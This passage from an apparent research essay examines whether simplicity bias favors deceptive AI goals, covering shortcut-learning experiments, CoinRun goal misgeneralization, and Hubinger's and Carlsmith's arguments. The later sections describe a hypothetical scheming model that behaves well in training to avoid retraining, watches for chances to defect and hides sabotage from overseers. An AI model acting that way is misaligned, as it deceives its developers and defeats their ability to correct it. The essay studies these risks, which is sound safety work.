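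When Du instead let the digit determine the label, the network followed the digit 99.2 percent of the time and made almost no use of the photograph. The network therefore used the complex feature only to the extent that the simple one did not determine the label. This suggests that the result of Shah and colleagues is due more to giving the network a simple feature that was sufficient by itself than to a general inability to use complex features.

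Gradient starvation explains this well. A network that uses only the digit can't classify any of Du's training examples confidently, so every example keeps producing gradient that favors using the photograph. The noisy linear feature is harder to explain this way, since the examples it misclassified should have produced some gradient too. Perhaps the difference is that these were only a small share of the examples, few enough for the network to memorize. Neither experiment tested this explanation. Du adds that such a strict hierarchy may be hard to observe in practice, because it comes from synthetic data designed to bring it out.

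### Current vision models

The original result also appears in a newer type of image network. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, repeated the test with joined digits and photographs on a small vision transformer, which shares its general design with modern language models. It scored 99.85 percent on ordinary test images, 99.85 percent with the photographs scrambled, and 48.05 percent with the digits scrambled.

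Zhang and colleagues also trained the transformer with a penalty that favors simpler functions. It had improved generalization on ordinary image and text tasks, but here it made no difference, and the score with scrambled digits was 47.95 percent. They describe this as a failure case of their method, which they had expected to perform poorly when the simpler feature is also the less robust one.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) complicates the claim that networks ignore the photographs altogether. It treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features and reports that, by this measure, networks generally do respond to the photographs. Scrambling tests measure only whether the final answer depends on a feature. A network might represent something about the photograph internally and still base its answer on the digit.

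Perfect shortcuts are rare outside the laboratory, so it matters how quickly the effect weakens when a shortcut is less reliable. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid an artificial texture over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object. They trained two convolutional networks from scratch, and separately trained simple classifiers on fixed image features, most of them from pretrained models. These models included DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The table gives their results on test images in which the texture belonged to a different class from the object.

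| Texture matches object in training | Fixed features: answer follows object | Fixed features: answer follows texture | From scratch: answer follows object | From scratch: answer follows texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

With fixed features, a texture that was right three times out of four had a moderate effect, while a perfectly reliable texture determined most answers. The networks trained from scratch relied on texture much more, even when it was unreliable, perhaps partly because they were poor at recognizing the objects when texture was no help. Good pretraining seems to offer some protection, because it gives the classifier features that already describe objects. The comparison is rough, because the averages for fixed features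 include raw pixels. The experiment also tests only the classifier trained on top of the features, so it can't show which shortcuts the pretrained models themselves had learned.

Any protection may also be short-lived. Park and colleagues took the networks they had trained from scratch with an uninformative texture and trained them further on images where the texture always matched the correct label. After one pass, the networks followed the texture in 82.7 percent of conflicting cases, and after 48 passes they followed it every time. Shah and colleagues saw a milder shift, in which networks that had started with slab features began to use a linear one.

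All of these experiments used shortcuts that the researchers had planted. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts that already exist in large image collections. People often photograph the same kinds of things in similar ways. Football pictures, for instance, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Cameras and image compression leave faint traces in the pixels, which a network can use as evidence about the subject.

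To test whether networks do this, Stojnić and colleagues compressed the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and varied how strongly the compression setting correlated with the label. As the correlation grew, the networks' answers depended more on compression. Accuracy on the original test images fell noticeably only when the correlation was strong. They also selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned images with stronger, natural or weaker correlations between camera settings and subject matter. Models trained on the set with the strongest correlations were the most easily misled by camera type. These results are good evidence that shortcut learning occurs in realistic pretraining, although the damage at natural levels of correlation seems much smaller than in the slab experiments.

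Other work finds natural shortcuts by examining trained models. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) identifies ImageNet classes in which several different models rely strongly on parts of the image other than the object. Such cases are easy to overcount, because a model can also fail under new conditions simply because the task has become harder. According to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), many errors by CLIP models, the family that includes OpenCLIP, were attributed to image backgrounds in one benchmark but were actually caused by unusual viewpoints, changes of scale and confusion between similar categories.

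One of the best-known examples of a shortcut is in dispute. Earlier tests with conflicting cues suggested that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet prefer texture to shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead suppressed one cue at a time. They found that the networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts, and that newer architectures and training methods substantially reduced this reliance. Models for medical images relied more on color, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. The features a network prefers therefore depend partly on its field of use and are hard to predict from a general notion of simplicity.

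A stronger simplicity bias can help models under new conditions. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the strength of this bias in CLIP models before training them further. Models with a stronger bias did better on two distribution-shift tests, one of which used wildlife photographs, but were less robust to adversarial attacks. Chang and colleagues call a model simpler if it responds more to broad patterns in an image than to fine detail. By that standard, a simpler model should be less sensitive to the faint pixel traces that Stojnić and colleagues describe. But Stojnić and colleagues explain the shortcut by saying that such traces are simpler than high-level concepts, so the two groups use "simple" in different senses.

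*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) likewise concludes that the bias works very well on average but is not ideal for every task. It traces much of the bias to design choices, especially activation functions, that researchers settled on by trial and error. If that is right, new designs could strengthen or weaken the bias.

Together, the recent tests suggest that even current architectures still rely almost entirely on a shortcut when it is simple and perfectly reliable. When the pretrained features are good and the shortcut is imperfect, the degree of reliance varies. In natural image collections, models still rely on shortcuts, but usually less, and researchers often find it hard to separate this reliance from other causes of error.

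### Features and motives

The joined images are a counterexample to the idea that the simplest solution that fits the training data is the intended one, since designers who wanted a truck detector would have ended up with a digit reader. Someone who expects simplicity to produce honesty therefore has to show that honesty is the simplest solution, and can't infer that it is simplest because designers intend it.

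The result with the noisy feature also weakens the hope that training will find the intended rule if that rule is more accurate. In that experiment, every complex feature was more accurate than the simple one, and the networks still relied on the simple one. Training might likewise produce a simple dishonest policy even if a more complex honest policy would score slightly better. The likelihood of this depends on the size of the difference in score, and perhaps on whether the model can memorize the exceptions to the simpler rule.

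The experiments don't support the opposite rule, that simple solutions are usually wrong. Shah and colleagues chose features that would reveal a preference for simplicity, so their results don't measure how often simple and intended solutions coincide in practice. The ordinary success of neural networks suggests they coincide often, at least when conditions stay the same.

The experiments also provide little evidence about goals or motives. The scrambling test works because a digit and a photograph occupy separate parts of an image, so a researcher can change one without changing the other. A researcher can't find out whether a model is a saint or a schemer by scrambling part of its input.

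Gradient starvation also has limited relevance to honesty. It explains why a network may never learn a feature that it doesn't need, but the stock-trading system has to learn whether a merger is likely, because its trades depend on it. We don't know whether its answers will draw on that knowledge or on something else it has learned, such as what a human grader expects to hear. These experiments don't resolve that uncertainty, because a classifier that only produces labels has no second task that would force it to learn the neglected feature.

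## The case that deceptive goals are simpler

The shortcut experiments concern classifiers, which have no goals. People who expect simplicity to favor deception extend the lesson to systems that plan and act, where the unintended solution would be a goal instead of a feature. The extension takes several steps:

1. When several solutions fit the training data, training tends to produce the simplest one.
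2. This holds for the goals of systems that act as well as for the features that classifiers use.
3. A capable model has a goal that could be different while its knowledge and planning ability stayed the same.
4. A capable model with almost any long-term goal will behave well in training, because it understands that good behavior serves that goal.
5. Some of these goals are simpler than the intended goal, and the saving exceeds the cost of the extra reasoning that deception requires.
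6. Training therefore tends to produce a deceptive model.

Hubinger defends this argument for complex training objectives. Belrose and Pope reject it mainly at step 3, because they deny that a network has a goal separate from its behavior. Carlsmith mainly questions the size of the saving in step 5. The best-known experiments bear on step 2.

### An agent that learned to go right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the CoinRun experiment that Hubinger cites, to test whether an agent could keep its skills under new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places,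 the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained for 200 million steps got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see, and their agent missed the coin less often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on that agent's behavior, though apparently not much.

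Running to the right and running to the wall would have worked equally well in training. To test which the agent had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. An actor chose the agent's moves, and a critic estimated future reward to guide the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them, so the critic had learned a different proxy for the coin than the actor had.

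When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and placing it at random in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result, in which training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

Other proxy goals have been harder to train away. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three grid worlds and varied the share of levels in which the proxy and the intended goal called for different behavior. In one world, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 percent of levels.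 The threshold was also about 10 percent in a second world, but 1 percent was enough in the third.

These experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but weaker evidence that it learns the simplest goal. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn either because they use simpler features or because they offer more frequent feedback. In another of their games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The agent trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On later levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Keys are not obviously simpler than chests, so the agent may have learned to pursue them just because collecting them was the more common step toward reward.

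Which feature counts as simple also differs between agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time, which fits the idea that color is simpler than shape. In a larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape generally guided agents' choices more strongly than color. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses in small mazes and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Researchers can't easily use a preference for simple goals to predict what an agent will pursue if they learn which goal was simple only after training.

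The agents in these experiments were not deceptive. They did not know they were in training, and moving the coin exposed their error and helped to correct it. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* sees the 2 percent result as a reason for optimism. Countless strange goals would fit a training set with a few moved coins, yet the agent learned the ordinary goal of getting the coin. Another commenter replies that those strange goals fit the data only if the agent can scheme. An agent that wants something unrelated to coins will collect them if it understands that this keeps its trainers satisfied, and the CoinRun agent was far too limited to understand that. If the reply is right, we can't infer from the success with moved coins what would happen with an agent that understood its training.

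### Three models that all fetch the coin

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger takes the CoinRun remedy further and supposes that the training data are so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its trainers want. Such a model would fetch the coin wherever it lies. He then compares three kinds of model that would do this for different reasons, using an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher.

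In the analogy, God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it closely and follows it. Blaise Pascal wants other things, perhaps to do mathematics, but follows the Bible to the letter because he is afraid of hell.

A model like Jesus has the intended goal built in. If the trainers want gold coins, its goal fully specifies what a gold coin is. A model like Luther has a goal that points to the trainers' wishes, and it uses its knowledge of the world to work out what they are. A model like Pascal has a different long-term goal, and it fetches gold coins now to avoid further training. Hubinger calls these models internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned.

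To decide which of them training would produce, Hubinger considers a scenario he calls low path dependence, in which training reaches the same simplest solution whatever happens early on. As evidence he cites "grokking", in which a network trained on arithmetic does poorly on new problems for a long time and then settles on exactly the right algorithm. He also cites evidence that SGD finds solutions similar to those found by randomly sampling parameters. But copies of the language model BERT, trained further on identical data, sometimes generalized in completely different ways, which is evidence against the scenario. Hubinger leans only slightly toward low path dependence.

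Some of the experiments also count against this argument. When Shah and colleagues added noise to their linear feature, their networks kept using that feature and memorized the exceptions, although a single complex feature would have fit all the data. Brown and Young trained many of their agents on one object and then on another. An agent's preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, reversing their order could greatly change the agent's final preferences. These networks were small, but the agents' goals depended on their training history, which would not happen if training always led to the single simplest goal.

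Suppose, however, that the scenario holds. Hubinger divides the complexity of a model into three parts:

complexity = world model + planning procedure + goal.

All three models need the same understanding of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ only in their goals. The model with the built-in goal has to store the whole training objective. The model with the pointer can store less, but its pointer must pick out the right thing in every case. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a short pointer to its mother, but it will follow a human if it sees one first. The deceptive model can have the simplest possible long-term goal. Making the training objective more complex lengthens the first two models' goals but not the deceptive model's, so Hubinger concludes that simplicity should favor the deceptive model once the objective is complex enough.

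In Hubinger's view, a deceptive model doesn't have to store a plan to deceive. This answers an objection from the hopeful side, that such a model needs everything an honest model needs and the plan as well. The network's weights, its trained parameters, hold the goal, the knowledge and a general ability to plan. Each time the model runs, it uses these to work out that it should behave well. That conclusion exists only in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing an input. The deceptive model would then be slower than the others but not more complex.

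### How much a simpler goal saves

Simplicity could favor deceptive goals because simpler goals take fewer parameters to represent, or because SGD prefers simple functions as such. Carlsmith finds the first reason more convincing. A preference for simple functions presumably helps networks because patterns in the world tend to be simple, but he points out that this explanation doesn't extend easily to goals. A network that predicts the weather can be right or wrong about a pattern in the world, but unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no correct goal for a network to learn. SGD might still prefer simple goals, though the success of deep learning gives less reason to expect this than to expect a preference for simple patterns.

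As in the counting argument, many goals could motivate a schemer, but few would make a model behave well without scheming. The simplest goal in the larger group is probably simpler than the simplest in the smaller one, which would favor scheming if SGD selects for simple goals. How much this matters depends on how much simpler that goal is.

Carlsmith begins with a generous estimate, assuming that a model with a trillion parameters spends 1 percent of them on concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept would then take up at most about a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal needed only one parameter would save 999,999 parameters, roughly a millionth of the model.

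But even this saving is mostly illusory, because a schemer must also understand what its trainers mean by honesty in order to fake it. Since the schemer already has the concept, the comparison should count only the extra complexity of using honesty as a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but for someone who understands both, it isn't obvious that pursuing one takes more machinery than pursuing the other.

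We can picture the model's concepts as entries in a numbered database and its goal as "pursue the thing at this location". In Carlsmith's example, the intended goal is at location 12,634, and some goal suitable for a schemer is among the first hundred. Written in binary, 12,634 has 14 digits and 100 has 7, so the schemer's goal takes 7 fewer bits to specify, ignoring the bits needed to mark where each number ends. The complexity of honesty as a concept matters here only if more complicated concepts have higher numbers, and Carlsmith sees no strong reason why they should.

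He also gives a rough upper limit on how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. With 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, the model could give each one its own 50-bit address. If the intended goal has an address of average length, a schemer's goal would save only 50 bits even if it needed no address at all. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

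Whether so small a saving matters depends on how simplicity influences training. If simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses, the relevant measure is the fraction of parameters saved, and 50 in a trillion will hardly affect the reward. In Hubinger's scenario, the absolute number of bits could matter a great deal. Suppose that each extra bit halves the probability of a model, as in the bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues use when a is 1 and the bound is tight. Saving 7 bits then makes the schemer 128 times as probable, and saving 50 bits makes it about a million billion times as probable. Carlsmith is less worried by the same 50 bits because he does not assume that SGD chooses models in proportion to their simplicity.

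Hubinger doesn't claim to know how large the honest model's disadvantage is. He describes alignment as some number of bits "underwater", meaning that developers have to push training that many bits toward the honest model to compensate. Ten bits would be manageable, perhaps by combining several models, but ten thousand might require a fundamentally different way of training. If the pointer picture is roughly right, the disadvantage from goals alone is in the manageable range.

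This argument easily turns back into a counting argument. If every address is 50 bits long, no goal is simpler than any other. Suppose one concept in a thousand would make a schemer's goal, so that there are about a trillion such goals for each intended one. Schemers as a group would then have an advantage of about 40 bits if all the addresses were equally probable, although no individual schemer would be simpler than the honest model. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* treats the two arguments as equivalent for this reason. A specification that leaves the choice of goal to chance is shorter than one that includes a particular goal. Carlsmith prefers to keep the arguments separate, because it is easy to slide from claiming that schemers' goals are common to claiming that each one is simple. The group advantage also depends on the assumption that all the addresses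 are equally probable, and Belrose and Pope's objection to the principle of indifference applies directly to that assumption.

Strong selection for simple goals would also mean that training could produce goals unrelated to the training tasks. Carlsmith supposes, for illustration, that "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal available to a model that understands physics. Training should then produce models with this goal, even if every training task was about gold coins. He finds this hard to believe, and the existing experiments don't support it. The CoinRun agent went right, which had always led to the coin, and Brown and Young's agents tended to pursue objects that shared features with their training goals. A defender could reply that goals which come up often in training are simpler for the model to adopt, but that would make the intended goal simpler too, since it comes up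 more than almost anything else.

Hubinger's alternative scenario, in which the path of training matters, avoids the hydrogen prediction. The model starts with a proxy, such as a liking for gold coins, and then learns how its training works. SGD could correct the proxy through many small adjustments, each with a smaller benefit than the last. Or it could extend the proxy into a wish for gold coins forever, which would give the model its own reason to do everything the trainers want. Hubinger thinks the second path is shorter and improves performance faster. This argument depends on deception being easy to reach, not on it being simplest, so the evidence about simplicity bias does little to support it.

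### The price of extra reasoning

A schemer has to think about things that an honest model can ignore. According to Carlsmith, it must decide to behave well for the sake of a later goal, check whether the time has come to stop, and avoid discovery if it sabotages its work in the meantime. He thinks this decision is probably easy for a sophisticated model, but recognizing a real opportunity may be much harder. He compares it to planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police control much of what people see and regularly set traps.

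He offers a rough calculation for the easiest part. Suppose a network can carry out 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and a schemer needs ten of them to conclude that good behavior serves its goal. The schemer then uses 0.1 percent of its computation before it starts on the task. The generous estimate above put the saving from a simpler goal at 0.0001 percent of the parameters, a percentage a thousand times smaller. This seems to favor the honest model, although nobody knows how to weigh computation against parameters.

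The calculation also depends on how the model works. Carlsmith notes that the reasoning might run in parallel with useful work, and that a model with memory might need to do it only once. A model that writes thousands of words before answering could do it in one sentence. But storing the conclusion would take up parameters, which would reduce whatever the schemer had saved by having a simpler goal.

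Hubinger agrees that deceptive models are slower than honest ones, but he doubts that this offers protection. Developers build larger models because extra computation lets them find simpler and better algorithms. He supports this with an experiment on translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new data. He infers that a strong preference for fast models would produce poor ones. But smaller networks have fewer parameters as well as less computation, and either could explain the result.

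Carlsmith suggests that the extra reasoning could require additional parameters as well as time, for instance to judge when to defect. If the schemer's goal takes only 7 fewer bits to specify, as in the pointer example, then any special machinery that takes more than 7 bits makes the schemer the more complex model. Hubinger's argument therefore works only if general planning ability supplies nearly everything that deception requires.

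Carlsmith tentatively thinks the extra reasoning outweighs the simpler goal. Both effects might be smaller than that of an incidental choice, such as when to stop training, in which case neither would determine what kind of model developers get. He finds the looser counting argument more persuasive, but describes even that as a reason for agnosticism about what SGD prefers.

### Whether there is a goal to simplify

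All of these estimates assume that models have goals whose lengths can be compared. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes this assumption. In it, Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the view that a goal is a real component that explains a system's behavior. They defend goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many habits triggered by different situations, and that "goal" is a label people apply to the resulting pattern. If they are right, SGD can't select a simple goal that then produces the behavior, because the goal is only a description of behavior the network has learned.

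They also argue that storing goals separately from skills would be wasteful. A network that could pursue any goal equally well would have to keep information useless for its actual task and couldn't take the shortcuts that the task allows. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable parts. We should therefore expect skills and goals to be mixed together.

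A system with an explicit inner objective need not pursue it in any general sense. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the language model proposes enough plans, the classifier will pick an absurd one that happens to score well, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating. It won't pick a plot to blackmail the administrators, because nothing in its training would give such a plot an especially good score. The example is a fair warning against reading too much into the word "objective", but it applies less clearly to a model that reasons about the consequences of its actions, which is the kind Hubinger has in mind.

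The experiments with agents support both sides to some extent. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, the actor ran through the wall while the critic valued standing beside it, so no single goal could describe the whole agent. That looks more like a collection of habits than a single stored goal. Brown and Young, however, found their agents' choices surprisingly orderly. They used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in other pairs. The predictions were right 89.73 percent of the time, although the agents had never been trained to choose between such pairs. A reductionist can accept this, since a score may only summarize behavior. But if short summaries predict what agents do in new situations, it is reasonable to ask which summaries training tends to produce.

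Hubinger treats the clean division into knowledge, planning and goal as a concrete picture that he expects to generalize, though he thinks real systems will be a mess. Carlsmith suggests that if a model's aims are a jumble of tastes and local habits, a model whose habits all concern its task may do better than one that works for a distant reward. He compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other because he will eventually get paid. He would bet on the first, though he puts little weight on the analogy.

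Denying that goals are separable therefore seriously weakens the argument from simplicity, which depends on comparing the lengths of goals. It does less to remove the worry about deception, which can be stated in terms of behavior alone: a model might act well whenever its developers can correct it and badly when they can't. Belrose and Pope reply that selection only needs to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. For example, evolution didn't have to produce frogs that aim at flies rather than at small black dots, as long as the frogs got fed. But the CoinRun agent also behaved well in every situation it was likely to meet in training, and it often went right instead of getting the coin once researchers moved the coin. Belrose and Pope would predict an agent's behavior from the patterns in its training data, but the training levels fit going right just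 as well as getting the coin. They acknowledge that it remains an open question which of several such patterns an agent will follow in an unfamiliar situation.

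## Whether both arguments mean the same simplicity

Shah and colleagues call a feature simple if a boundary with few linear pieces can use it to separate the classes. Hubinger calls a model simple if the algorithm it runs takes little code to write. A preference for simple features implies a preference for simple deceptive goals only if these two measures rank solutions in roughly the same order and training follows that order. Otherwise, a network that classifies images by the digit and ignores the photograph is little evidence about which goals training favors.

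### The measures in use

Hubinger's measure is close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a function, written K(f) in the bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues. He imagines rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python and asking how long the code would be. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, calls this re-writing simplicity. He often prefers parameter simplicity, roughly how few parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. This measure avoids choosing a programming language and concerns a resource that SGD actually has to work with, though he leaves open how to measure it.

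Other researchers look at how quickly a function's output changes as its input changes. They break the function into waves and call it simple if the slow waves dominate, so a gentle slope is simple and a fine checkerboard is complex. For functions of yes-or-no inputs, the counterpart of frequency is degree. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, every function is a weighted sum of products of bits, and *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) describes simplicity bias in this setting as a preference for products of few bits. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

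½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃,

which consists mostly of single-bit terms. The parity of the same bits, meaning whether an odd or even number of them are −1, is just x₁x₂x₃, the term of highest degree.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, count input directions instead. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs. They say a network has a simplicity bias if its answers depend almost entirely on a few directions, even though another network could classify accurately using only the rest. They prove that if a single threshold on one feature separates the classes, and training converges, a very wide network with one hidden layer relies on that feature alone, no matter how many other features separate the classes with a more complicated boundary. This result covers a much broader range of data than the theorem of Shah and colleagues,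 but it still assumes that the features vary independently within each class.

They then trained such networks on top of ResNet-50, a pretrained image network that represents each picture as 2,048 numbers. To test which directions mattered, they combined one image's component along a few directions with the rest of another image. With two classes of photograph, a single direction was nearly enough to determine the network's answer. The network classified 93.05 percent of ordinary images correctly. On mixed images, its answer matched the label of the image that supplied the single direction 89.94 percent of the time, and the label of the image that supplied the rest 49.53 percent of the time, which is about chance. A second network, trained without the directions the first one used, made noticeably different mistakes.

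These directions are simple only relative to ResNet-50, however. One direction among its 2,048 features can be a very complicated function of the pixels.

A function can also be called simple if a network learns it quickly, and researchers sometimes use learning speed to estimate description length. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature uses several inequivalent notions of simplicity, and that networks often learn low-frequency waves before high-frequency ones. This partly links learning speed to frequency, but the link doesn't extend to all the measures of simplicity.

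### Parity and an arbitrary linear rule

Suppose each input has 50 bits. An input satisfies the parity rule if an odd number of 25 chosen bits are 1. It satisfies the linear rule if the weighted sum of all 50 bits, each with its own arbitrary weight, is above a threshold.

A program for the parity rule needs 50 bits to specify which input bits count, plus one short instruction. A program for the linear rule needs 400 bits to list its 50 weights, if each weight has 8 bits of precision. The parity rule is therefore simpler by about 350 bits on this measure, but the other measures give different answers.

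| Measure | Parity of 25 chosen bits | Linear rule with 50 arbitrary weights |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | about 50 bits, plus a short instruction | about 400 bits, plus a short instruction |
| Decision boundary | 25 parallel cuts are enough | 1 cut |
| Degree | 25 | mostly 1 |
| Input directions | 1 (the total of the chosen bits) | 1 (the weighted total) |
| Gradient descent | usually fails | succeeds easily |

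Gradient descent finds the linear rule easily because most bits correlate slightly with the answer on their own, which gives training a signal about each weight. Parity gives no such signal, because knowing even 24 of the 25 relevant bits allows a prediction no better than chance.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) tested this on parities of randomly chosen subsets of the input bits. The network had one hidden layer with ten units per input bit, enough to represent any of these parities exactly. Its accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the number of input bits grew, and at around 30 bits it did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

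They also proved a bound that explains the failure. Fix the network's parameters and let the target range over all 2^d parities of d bits. The variance of the gradient across these targets is at most

G² / 2^d,

where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. With 50 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than G divided by 33 million, which is comparable to the rounding error in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network would not solve the problem.

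Parities of only a few bits are learnable, but the difficulty rises much faster than the program length. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) cites results showing that learning the parity of k bits out of d takes roughly d^(k−1) examples. With 50 inputs, that is about 2,500 examples for three relevant inputs and 2 × 10^15 for ten. Specifying which inputs are relevant takes 14 bits of program for three and 33 for ten, so 19 more bits of program require nearly a trillion times as much data.

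The parity of all 50 bits has an even shorter program, since it doesn't need to list which bits count. But it is not always hard to learn, because the difficulty of large parities comes mainly from not knowing which bits count. Abbe and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the starting weights. A network with one hidden layer can learn the full parity perfectly in a manageable number of steps if every first-layer weight starts at exactly +1 or −1. If the weights start from the usual bell-shaped distribution, the same kind of network does no better than guessing unless training lasts exponentially long.

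This is because with weights of +1 and −1, the total that reaches each hidden unit already determines the parity of the input. Small random changes to these weights, around 1/d, do no harm, but large ones prevent learning. The starting weights therefore determine whether training finds this function, although they don't affect the length of the shortest program that computes it.

Intermediate steps can also make a parity learnable. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a transformer in phases, each of which adds one more bit. The model produces an intermediate result representing the parity of the bits so far, and in the next phase it only has to combine that result with the new bit. This method did substantially better than giving the model the same sequence of tasks without intermediate results. A function that a model can't learn in one step may therefore be easy to learn once the model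 has learned most of its components. This matters for large models because they have learned a great deal before honesty training begins.

### Where program length might still matter

Parity shows that gradient descent does not simply find the shortest program that fits the data. Program length could still have some influence, for example through weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights a little at every step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store weights at fixed precision, the smallest total weight that can compute a function f approaches

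K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f), its Kolmogorov complexity, grows. The total is in units of the smallest nonzero weight. A function that takes 1,000 bits to describe needs a total of about 100, and one that takes a million bits needs about 50,000. A training procedure that really found the smallest weights that fit the data would therefore come close to choosing the shortest program.

This is the best theoretical support for treating program length as what training minimizes, but it applies only to the global optimum, the best of all possible parameter settings. For example, a network with small weights can compute a parity, but gradient descent usually doesn't find such a network. Musat also considered drawing parameters in proportion to their probability instead of taking the best ones, and thinks common distributions over weights are unlikely to approximate a preference for short programs.

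Program length also depends on the language. A program in one language will run in another if we add an interpreter, so the lengths of a function's shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most the length of the interpreter. For very complex functions this constant hardly matters, and many discussions ignore it. Carlsmith doubts that we can ignore it when comparing goals. The previous section's estimates of what a deceptive goal saves were 7 bits and at most 50 bits. If an interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the bound is too loose to settle whether the honest or the deceptive goal is shorter. The answer could depend on whether the language has a short word for honesty or for hydrogen.

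*Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that the claim that networks have a bias toward simplicity is informative only if we choose the measure of simplicity before looking at what the networks favor. Any method of prediction corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so we can always describe it as favoring what is simple by some measure. Carlsmith warns against a similar confusion, which he calls trivial simplicity. If a detective starts with a thousand equally likely suspects, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". If we call the first hypothesis simpler for that reason, the claim that simpler hypotheses are more probable is true by definition. Likewise, if "simple" just means "what training tends to find", we can't use the simplicity of deceptive goals as evidence that training will find them.

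For a pretrained model, the relevant language is presumably that of its own concepts. A goal's simplicity then depends on how much must be added for the model to pursue a concept it already has, as the earlier comparison of pleasure and wabi-sabi suggested. Musat mentions a formal version of this idea by Ebtekar and colleagues, who measure program length given access to all the information that already exists. Measuring simplicity this way removes some of the arbitrariness, but it also means that two models with the same architecture can have different simplest goals if their training differed.

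### How easily a network can extract a feature

Shortcut experiments usually make the shortcut simpler than the intended feature, so it is unclear whether the network relies on the shortcut because it is simpler. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties other than simplicity, predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the label) and availability (how easily the network can extract the feature from the input).

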